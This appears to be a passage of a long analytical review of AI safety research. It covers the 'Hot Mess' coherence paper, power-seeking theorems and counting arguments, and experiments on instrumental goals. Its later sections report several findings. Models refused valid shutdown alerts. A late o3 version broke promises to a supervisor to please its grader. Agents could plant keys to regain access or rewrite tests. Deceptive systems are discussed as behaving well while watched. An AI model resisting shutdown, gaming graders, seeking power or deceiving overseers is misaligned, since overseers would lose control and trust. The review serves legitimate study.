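*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the survey at most shows that coherence, as the raters understood it, is unrelated to how much harm one agent can do to another. A commenter on the post gave the example of an imaginary civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living next to nematode worms than next to people, even though the worms may be more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something similar, suggesting that an entity's effective ability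 is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. An entity that coherently applies a fifth of its 1,000 units of ability then achieves more than one that applies half of its 100.

### Error-incoherence

The 2026 paper replaces these judgements with a measurement. It splits a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

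Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how far separate attempts scatter around that average. For a set of questions, we divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

The simplest case is a unit test, an automatic check on whether one part of a program works. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of a coding agent's attempts that pass. Then bias² is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the error is 1 − p:

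| Attempts that pass, out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

For one unit test, the error-incoherence is the pass rate. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would disappear if we ran the agent again. Suppose two agents both have a 10% error rate on 100 tests. One always fails the same ten, so running it again never helps, and its error-incoherence is 0%. The other has a 10% chance of failing each test, so a second attempt fixes 90% of its failures on average, and its error-incoherence is 90%.

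Hägele and colleagues associate consistent errors with pursuing the wrong goal, and inconsistent ones with accidents. But a model can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. If it has learned the wrong melting point for a metal, it will give the same wrong answer every time. RobertM adds that a broken model that gives one fixed answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

### What happened when models reasoned for longer

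In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question, from four sources:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software and unit tests check the result.
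- Safety questions about matters such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives.

For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten selections with three attempts each. The variance therefore includes a model's sensitivity to the examples as well as the randomness in its sampling.

Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, in SWE-bench, by how many actions the models took. Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers consider this their most robust finding.

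Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget, which tells a model to think for longer on every question, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

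*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* accepts the correlation but attributes it to the questions rather than the models. Perhaps a short argument can make only one answer to a question look right, while longer arguments can make three look right. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. This explanation is plausible for multiple-choice questions but less natural for SWE-bench, where the agent has no list of answers to choose from.

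The results from the safety questions are weaker. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt, which hardly suggests a settled wish to survive. But the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest they found. Their plots for the multiple-choice safety questions also leave out sets with no noticeable trend. When they removed the answer options, they had no correct answer to measure bias against, so they measured only how much the text of the answers varied. Answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently can still add to that figure.

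### Mixed results with model size

The effect of making models larger depended on the test:

| Test | Error-incoherence as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Stays level or rises, with a noisy trend |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Rises |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |

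The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The blog post now describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the results better.

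The larger models make fewer errors even where error-incoherence rises. On the hardest questions, Qwen3's bias fell faster than its variance as the models grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that making a model larger makes its behaviour more erratic overall.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on whether a network learns the right target before it learns to pursue the target reliably. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to copy a program that moves downhill on the function

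f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions, and the function is a bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A sets the bowl's shape, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The program moves downhill in steps of a fixed length, 0.005.

It generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps and used them to train networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to write out the next step, digit by digit. The researchers then started each network from 4,096 points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The variance is the spread of the final positions that a network reaches from different starts, so this in effect tests whether the network has a small target set in Flint's sense. Each network always wrote the digit it rated most likely, so random sampling could not cause any of the variance.

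Larger networks finished closer to the bottom of the bowl. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| Network | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Large | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 99% |

The large network's final positions are closer together and centred almost exactly on the target. It is a much better optimising system than the smaller network, although its error-incoherence is nearly four times as high.

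Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. RobertM replies that the small networks missed the bottom because they could not reach it, not because they tended to go somewhere else. A commenter thought the experiment was still some evidence that models learn the right target first, but that the strength of this evidence was an open question.

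The experiment seems weak evidence about misaligned goals, because the training paths all led to the same place. In Hubinger's maze, "reach the door" and "reach something red" fitted the training equally well, so the system could learn the wrong one. Nothing in the bowl corresponds to the red objects. The experiment shows how quickly networks converge on a target that their training data identify clearly, but the worry about misalignment mostly concerns training that leaves the target ambiguous.

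### How rare are optimisers?

Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square has no area, so it has measure zero among the points of the square, and a dart with an infinitely fine point would have no chance of hitting it.

How much this matters depends on how exactly we specify the target. Take a simple family of dynamical systems, in which each step replaces a number x with ax + b. Suppose we choose a at random between −2 and 2, and b between −20 and 20:

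| What we require of the system | Share of systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| x settles at some value, wherever it starts | 1 in 2 |
| x settles within 0.1 of 5 | 1 in 400 |
| x settles at exactly 5 | Measure zero |

Half of these systems have an attractor, which is roughly what Flint's definition requires. The share falls to zero only when we name an exact target in advance. A system that seeks power would not need to be so exact, because coming close to its target would be bad enough.

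RobertM answers the argument by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which replied that systems able to write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among dynamical systems. Language models can do both because developers train them towards desired behaviour instead of picking them at random, so the rarity of that behaviour among all possible systems is irrelevant.

One of the paper's authors accepted this reply and said it was the point, since nearly every interesting property is rare in this sense and developers have to work for all of them. This answer saves the argument but makes it much weaker, because if optimising and writing English are both rare, we can't use their rarity to judge which is harder to train. The revised paper keeps the sentence about measure zero and a more modest claim from the original version, that we should not expect optimisation to be easier to train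 than other properties.

RobertM points out that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. The author replied that companies try to reduce total error and put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. That may be true, but it doesn't help the objection much, because if most of the error on long tasks is variance, as the paper found, a company can't remove most of the error without reducing variance too.

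### A model that almost never fails

RobertM's main example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If the second figure is the squared bias, the calculation is:

Error = 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001

Error-incoherence = 0.001 ÷ 0.001001 = 99.9%

Squaring the second figure first brings the result even closer to 100%. An agent that passes a unit test 999 times in 1,000 has almost exactly these values. By this measure it is almost entirely a "hot mess", although it almost never fails. RobertM asks why anyone should conclude that such a model will not coherently pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

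An author replied that this would be much better than the reverse. If the model pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. A commenter extended the argument to the common fear that training will produce a very competent system without properly setting its aim. Such a system should fail consistently, because it knows how to get what it is aiming for. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against this picture, although the commenter thought the paper's evidence was extremely weak.

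The argument works only if the tests give the system a chance to show its aim. RobertM complains that the paper largely assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well while people are watching. The author answered that a deceptive system would produce consistent errors, since it would reliably bring about an outcome people do not want. But it would do this only after it stopped cooperating. During the tests, its few errors might all be ordinary slips, in which case its error-incoherence would be close to 100%.

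The power-seeking argument also doesn't require a system to have the same goal on every attempt. Suppose an agent picks a different aim on each of ten attempts, and each time takes computing credits from another team to pursue it. The results have high variance, but the agent takes the credits every time. Instrumental convergence is the claim that different goals call for the same means. The same commenter considered a system that draws its aim at random and thought it would be unstable, because whatever changed its aim between attempts would probably change it during an attempt too. That is a reasonable reply for many systems, but it is weaker for an agent that writes down its aim at the start and keeps rereading it.

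In a reply, one of the authors conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That name leaves out two other things people mean by coherence: making few errors, and making errors that are consistent with one another within a single attempt. The second is closer to what a long plan for gaining power would require.

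They then revised the blog post. They added "natively" to the claim that language models "are dynamical systems, not optimizers", and replaced general references to incoherence with "error incoherence". They now call the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look like industrial accidents. In the list of implications, they replaced a warning that unpredictable systems are still dangerous with a closing limitation: the method needs a well-defined target, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

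### Errors that nothing corrects

Flint's optimising systems are dynamical systems, so on his definition the original wording drew a false contrast. A ball rolling into a valley, for example, is both a dynamical system and an optimising system. The revised wording is compatible with his view, since a model can start out with no target and acquire one through training. For a given agent, we need to know whether it has a small target set and which disturbances it can recover from on the way there.

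The paper's better argument is about recovery. Variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose an agent is trying to hold a quantity at zero, and each step adds a random error with a variance of 1. With no correction, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If the agent halves the existing deviation before each new error, the variance never rises above 1.34. The correcting agent is like Flint's ball, which rolls back after a nudge, whereas the uncorrected agent is like the satellite, which stays on its new orbit.

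An agent whose errors accumulate in this way is not robust in Flint's sense, because it does not recover from disturbances, which here are its own mistakes. The finding about longer reasoning is most usefully read as evidence that the models of 2025 were poor at noticing and undoing their mistakes. That would make it harder for them to carry out any long plan, whether or not its aim was to gain power.

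*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a more specific cause. An agent may read an important instruction early and then lose track of it over thousands of words of work. If so, repeating the instruction just before the decision should prevent the error. The post proposes this as an experiment but reports no results.

Hägele and colleagues did test one form of correction, averaging, by combining up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a model has a variance of 0.6 and a squared bias of 0.2, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging six answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence to 33%. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it cannot undo an action and try again. But it can when it is able to work on copies, as with much software.

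The same irreversibility makes inconsistent behaviour less reassuring than it sounds. If an agent tries to disable its monitoring in one run out of 100, a company that runs it 1,000 times should expect about ten such attempts. The agent might well behave better on a second run, but that doesn't help if it has already disabled its monitoring on the first.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Newer models can complete much longer tasks than the models in the paper could. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need for it, as one of its researchers explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.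 That March, METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth, but later models have much longer horizons than Opus 4.5.

These measurements also have weaknesses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cautions that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Models can score higher on METR's tests while their error-incoherence also rises, because a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds and error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. Suppose two models have the same time horizon because both succeed in half of their attempts at five-hour tasks. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The other solves every task in half of its attempts, so its error-incoherence is 50%. This answers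 a commenter on RobertM's post, who could not see how anyone could think agents were becoming less coherent while companies competed to raise their METR scores.

Longer horizons count against the idea that agents can't keep to a long plan. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a mistake at every step and never recovers from one. It has an even chance of finishing 60 steps only if its chance of a mistake at each step is at most about 1.15%. For 320 steps, the limit is about 0.22%. An agent can therefore manage longer tasks only by making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them. Either would also help it carry out a plan for gaining power, though longer horizons don't show that it has such a plan.

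Hägele and colleagues themselves expect one kind of consistent error to persist as models improve. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. Better models should reduce the first part, along with the variance, but would not reduce the second. If a coding agent's reward depends only on passing tests, and rewriting the tests is easier than repairing the program, a more capable agent may rewrite them more reliably.

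## Whether training gives networks goals that make power useful

Every version of the power-seeking argument depends on the system having a goal that power would help it achieve. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem is about most possible goals, so it is relevant to a trained network only if training could give it any of many goals and power would help with most of them.

Some researchers think that training rules out only the goals that would have led to poor performance in training, leaving an enormous variety of goals that could guide the network in unfamiliar situations. Others think that training produces a few particular tendencies, which we can study directly, and that we learn almost nothing by counting the alternatives.

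### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which they write as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used.

The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent took the best action in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, much as Hubinger's imaginary maze agent would go to the red objects.

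The set contains far more than these two goals. Training constrains the numbers for states the agent visited, but the numbers for all other states can be almost anything.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation. One action shuts it down, meaning it enters a final state once and collects no reward afterwards. The other actions lead to states it never saw in training, including some it can return to repeatedly.

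Suppose a cleaning robot is in an unfamiliar building with an off switch. Its learned goal happens to assign a reward of 8 to being off and 3 to being in the library. The robot gives less weight to later rewards, so all its future visits to the library together are worth two immediate ones, or 3 × 2 = 6. If the building offers nothing better, the robot switches itself off.

Swapping the two numbers makes being off worth 3 and the library worth 8 × 2 = 16, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The swapped goal fits the training equally well, because the robot had never been in either state.

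The same swap works for any numbers. Let V be the worth of all the agent's future visits to a state, counted in immediate visits. If shutdown is the best option, then

reward for shutdown ≥ reward for the other state × V

and if V is greater than 1, shutdown must have the larger of the two rewards. After the swap, the agent can collect that larger reward V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down.

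Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has partners that favour staying on, a different one for each state with a V above 1. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set at random, with equal probability, so with nine such states the chance of picking a goal that favours avoiding shutdown is at least 90%.

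n depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the agent can stay in a state forever once it gets there. With a discount rate of 0.9, the state has a V above 1 only if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a rate of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

### What the proof takes for granted

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold:

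| Assumption | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | The swap needs a goal to act on |
| Training picks at random from the compatible goals | This turns a share of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The theorem about permuted goals applies only to finite worlds |
| No reward is negative | An agent that expected losses everywhere might prefer to be off |
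| The agent gives enough weight to later rewards | An impatient agent might take one good reward and stop |
| The agent cannot get back to any state from training | Training has fixed the rewards of those states, so the proof cannot freely swap them |

The swap also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states from its training states, which is the reverse of the last assumption. If the robot could have walked from its training building to the library, a robot that valued the library at 8 might have gone there instead of cleaning. Its behaviour in training would then have been different, and the swapped goal would not be in the set.

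Tarsney counts this result among the power-seeking theorems, and says that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom meant it. This criticism is fair, but Krakovna and Kramar have a narrower aim than Bostrom. They want to know what happens after training, and the first two assumptions in the table matter most for that.

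### The mouse that went to the corner

Turner objected to both assumptions in an online discussion of the paper. He cited a network that controls a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the network received a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese.

A goal that rewards cheese in the training mazes and the bottom-left square in all others is training-compatible. So are countless equally arbitrary goals, and one drawn at random from this set would almost never send the mouse after cheese in a new maze or up to the top right. But the trained mouse tends to do one or the other. Turner says he predicted this from a simpler idea, that a network develops motivations tied to whatever regularly accompanied its past rewards.

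He also doubted that the network represents a reward function internally and optimises it, and he offered to bet on this.

Another commenter replied that the proof needs no such representation. The agent only has to behave as if it were optimising some reward function, just as an object has momentum whether or not it carries a label stating the amount. One of the paper's authors agreed, and said that they had meant "internal representation" in a broad sense, which could include the parts of the mouse network that respond to cheese. The author also conceded that we can't in general use the compatible set to predict what a network will do in a new situation, but maintained that we can still use it to predict that the network will tend to seek power.

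Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions. His complaint was that the assumptions are improbable, so the proof adds less to the case for worrying than it seems to. (He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons.)

The reply answers the objection about representation well, but it does not defend the assumption of a random draw, which is the weaker of the two assumptions. Grace's objection to the word "goal-directed" also applies, since a looser sense of "goal" is less useful for predicting what a network will do in new situations. Staying on would in principle serve both of the mouse's tendencies, because it could not reach the corner or the cheese if somebody switched it off first. But as with the Sokoban network, nothing in the mouse network's training would have led it to represent an off switch.

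### Reward and what a network comes to pursue

Training rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, but the network learned to seek a mixture of cheese and corners. Turner had already argued more generally, in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is a training signal and not necessarily the agent's goal. He thinks many people, including textbook writers, confused the two when they expected a sufficiently clever agent to pursue the reward itself.

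Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons. A robot that has come to care about binning rubbish has no reason to want that and some reason to avoid it, because if it came to care about buttons instead, it would leave the rubbish on the floor.

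Turner argues that selecting agents for getting high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward. He makes the same comparison to evolution that Hubinger and colleagues used, and adds that selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, as redness did in Hubinger's maze.

None of this is an argument against power-seeking. Turner's robot leaves the button alone to protect its present goal, and Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals as a convergent aim. In a footnote to the essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. If Turner is right, we can't infer a network's goal from its reward, but power might still be useful for whatever goal it has.

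Turner restricts the claim to methods that adjust a network directly according to how its actions turned out, without a learned model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, notes that the writer Gwern has argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that an agent will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such an agent unprompted.

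### Networks that get stuck early

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. In the same exchange, Ngo asked how an agent would come to have goals at all.

Ngo compared two starting points for training on a random reward. A highly intelligent agent that can plan far ahead but has no goals will probably develop strong instrumental goals. A network with random parameters will probably get stuck in some mediocre habit and never form the concept of a goal. He thought people had the first case in mind too often. Any real system has to start from the second, and developers choose its rewards along the way, so they might end up with an agent that is clever in many respects but has never learned to be ambitious on a large scale.

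He added that the goals agents might learn are very different from the reward functions we might write down. With gradient descent, it might be easy to build agents that follow rules and very hard to build agents that plan for results. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward would do well at their tasks without acquiring instrumental goals.

Turner answered that we can rule out some behaviour without knowing what an agent will do. He could not say how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let Turner checkmate him in two moves. Likewise, if we can see that an agent would lose most of its reward by being shut down, an agent cleverer than us can see it too. He agreed, though, that the difference between learned goals and reward functions was important.

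The comparison with Kasparov applies to an agent that already has the goal of winning, but Ngo was asking how a network acquires goals at all. His argument is less reassuring now than when he made it, because developers of language models apply reinforcement learning to networks already trained on a great deal of text about plans, money and off switches. Such a network is much closer to Ngo's first starting point than to his second. His remark about developers choosing the rewards still applies.

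Ngo also co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which claims that training would strengthen goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise it for misbehaving. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals that led to it. On this account, the problem is worse than if training merely failed to rule out bad goals.

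### Whether counting goals is evidence

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a short forum post, gives the general form of a counting argument: if we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Krakovna and Kramar's argument has this form, with goals that favour avoiding shutdown as the Xs.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, disputes a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's interests while planning to escape and gain power. According to this argument, a schemer could have any of a huge variety of ultimate goals, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers and we should expect to get one.

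The most effective reply is that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. Suppose we train a network to tell cats from dogs and then show it 100 new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label those pictures, all compatible with the training examples. Only one is entirely correct, and a labelling drawn at random would have about 50 mistakes on average. A well-trained network makes only a few. Its labelling is not a random draw from the compatible ones, so we could not have predicted the result by counting them.

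A defender of counting arguments objected that researchers had to work hard to find methods that generalise well. Before then, the defender argued, a pessimist who counted labellings would have been right to expect poor generalisation, and nobody has yet found the corresponding methods for preventing scheming. This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but it implies that the outcome depends on what training methods favour, which is what Belrose and Pope's side says we should study.

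Another commenter, who partly agreed with the essay, considered the strict counting argument very weak because it depends on all goals being equally likely. The looser version is only that scheming deserves some weight because so many goals could lead to it. The commenter thought this version was stronger, but still weak evidence.

The case against counting goals is convincing, but it doesn't show that trained networks are safe. In CoinRun, the agent may have learned either of two orderly goals, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. An agent switched off halfway does neither. If staying on serves both goals, we can predict that it would serve the agent's goal without considering the millions of arbitrary goals in the compatible set. We need a short list of the goals that training makes likely, and a check on whether power would serve them.

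### One model at successive stages of training

Experiments on language models give some idea of what training favours. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human feedback. Its 76 prompts fall into six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Comparing finished models is difficult because they usually differ in much besides the type of training.

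Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoid this problem by giving the same prompts to one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training after the initial reading of text. The model first learned to imitate example answers. It then learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Last came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a problem, for instance by running the model's code. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question:

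| Point in training | Responses showing the behaviour, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Released model | 9 | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and 3 began to. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance, although the abstract and the main text give different p-values, ranging from 0.009 to 0.03. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% in the released version.

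The peak at step 200 is less certain. The rates just before and after it are 34% and 38%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at that step, compared with 88% for the released model.

These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning pushes every model towards power whatever the reward. Alparslan and colleagues suggest the results arose because a program that checks sums gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. This explanation fits Ngo's remark about developers choosing the rewards.

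The prompts, however, are a poor test of goals that a model may have acquired in training. In one, the model is organising a conference on climate change and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt states the ultimate goal, asks for any steps that people might not immediately notice, and asks whether the model would consider subtle approaches. A model that proposes something underhand is pursuing a goal the prompt gave it, in a way the prompt encouraged. The judge was supposed to look for intermediate goals that nobody had requested, which is hard to do with a prompt like this.

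Giving a model a goal is still a fair way to test whether it treats power as a means, and agents in ordinary use also get most of their goals from prompts. But the model only described what it would do, and Alparslan and colleagues note that later training may have made it less likely to express such reasoning without removing the reasoning. They also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. If the later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a plan.

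### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another study of successive model versions found a tendency that grew over training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. These usually coincide, so the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

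The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

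| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents have to say that the grader and someone else want different things. In earlier trials, when the documents were about a single authority, models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

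Højmark and colleagues also ran tests using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

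This is better evidence about a network's own goals than InstrumentalEval provides. The prompt did not tell the model to please the grader, and the documents described what the grader rewards but not any AI acting on it, so the model's tendency to care about what the grader rewards came from training. The result also fits the first part of the account in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where a system behaves well because it expects to be scored.

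The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task. This doesn't refute Turner, who counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A version without safety training may also differ from the one the public used.

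Control over the grader would serve a goal like this, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the limit such a model might try to seize the reward process. But their tasks offered a choice between honesty and completion, or between two kinds of quotation mark, so they didn't test for this. A model that reliably gives a grader the answers it rewards is untrustworthy, but it may still not seek control of anything.

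### Leaving power out of the prompt

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a real opportunity to gain power without suggesting that they take it. Each model administered a Linux computer in a sealed environment and worked through ten tasks in a row. It could finish the tasks by ordinary means, but it could also, for example, leave itself a key for getting back in later.

An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers upheld 40 of these. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's total seems to reflect confusion, because it treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start them. When the researchers explicitly told Gemini to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged every run. The judge can therefore recognise blatant power-seeking, but it might miss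 subtle cases.

Threatening to terminate models with low scores did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. However, the threat did make Claude Opus 4.6 go back more often to repair tasks it had failed, and the model openly said it did this to stay above the threshold. Power-seeking was nearly nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer, and differences between tasks did not explain this.

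The totals are low partly because Azarm and colleagues counted refusals to stop work separately, although their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. During the runs, they sent an alert with a valid security code that told the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, mostly on the grounds that the message might be fake. Counting these refusals separately makes sense if the models were guarding against an impostor, as some in the ShutdownMod tests may have been, but not if they were protecting their work.

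The experiment is a good check on the claim that capable models will grab power whenever they can. But it doesn't compare training methods, and ten short tasks may give a model little use for power. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that run for days or weeks, in which control gained early could be useful later.

### Training on many different rewards

The theorems are about varying the reward, and none of these experiments does that systematically. Højmark and colleagues came closest when they checked their method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, having trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, each copy followed the authority it had been trained to please. Training was therefore easy to redirect between these three targets, but none of them required power.

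A more decisive experiment would make power useful under only some rewards. Researchers could start with many copies of one language model and a simulated office in which a copy can produce four kinds of result. One kind requires only the permissions the copy starts with, and the other three require control of an additional account. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four kinds in 24 ways, 18 of which give the highest value to a result that requires the account. The researchers would train several copies on each assignment and count how many take control of the account.

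If training is as retargetable as Turner and Tadepalli expect, the copies should take the account under about 18 of the 24 assignments. If networks get stuck early, as Ngo suggested, most copies will keep to their original permissions even when taking the account would earn more reward. Repeating the experiment with networks that start from random parameters would show how much of the result depends on the text that language models have already been trained on.

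Copies that take the account have only learned to do what was rewarded, so the important test comes after training. The researchers would put every copy in an unfamiliar setting, with no reward and no goal in the prompt, where it could prevent its own shutdown or gain some new kind of control. Krakovna and Kramar's argument implies that most copies should avoid shutdown, whichever assignment they trained on. If Turner is right that networks pursue whatever went with reward in training, copies that never needed the account should mostly leave these opportunities alone, while those that did need it might look for more.

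The researchers should also train some copies on rewards that companies use, because the 24 assignments give equal weight to every ordering and no developer does that.
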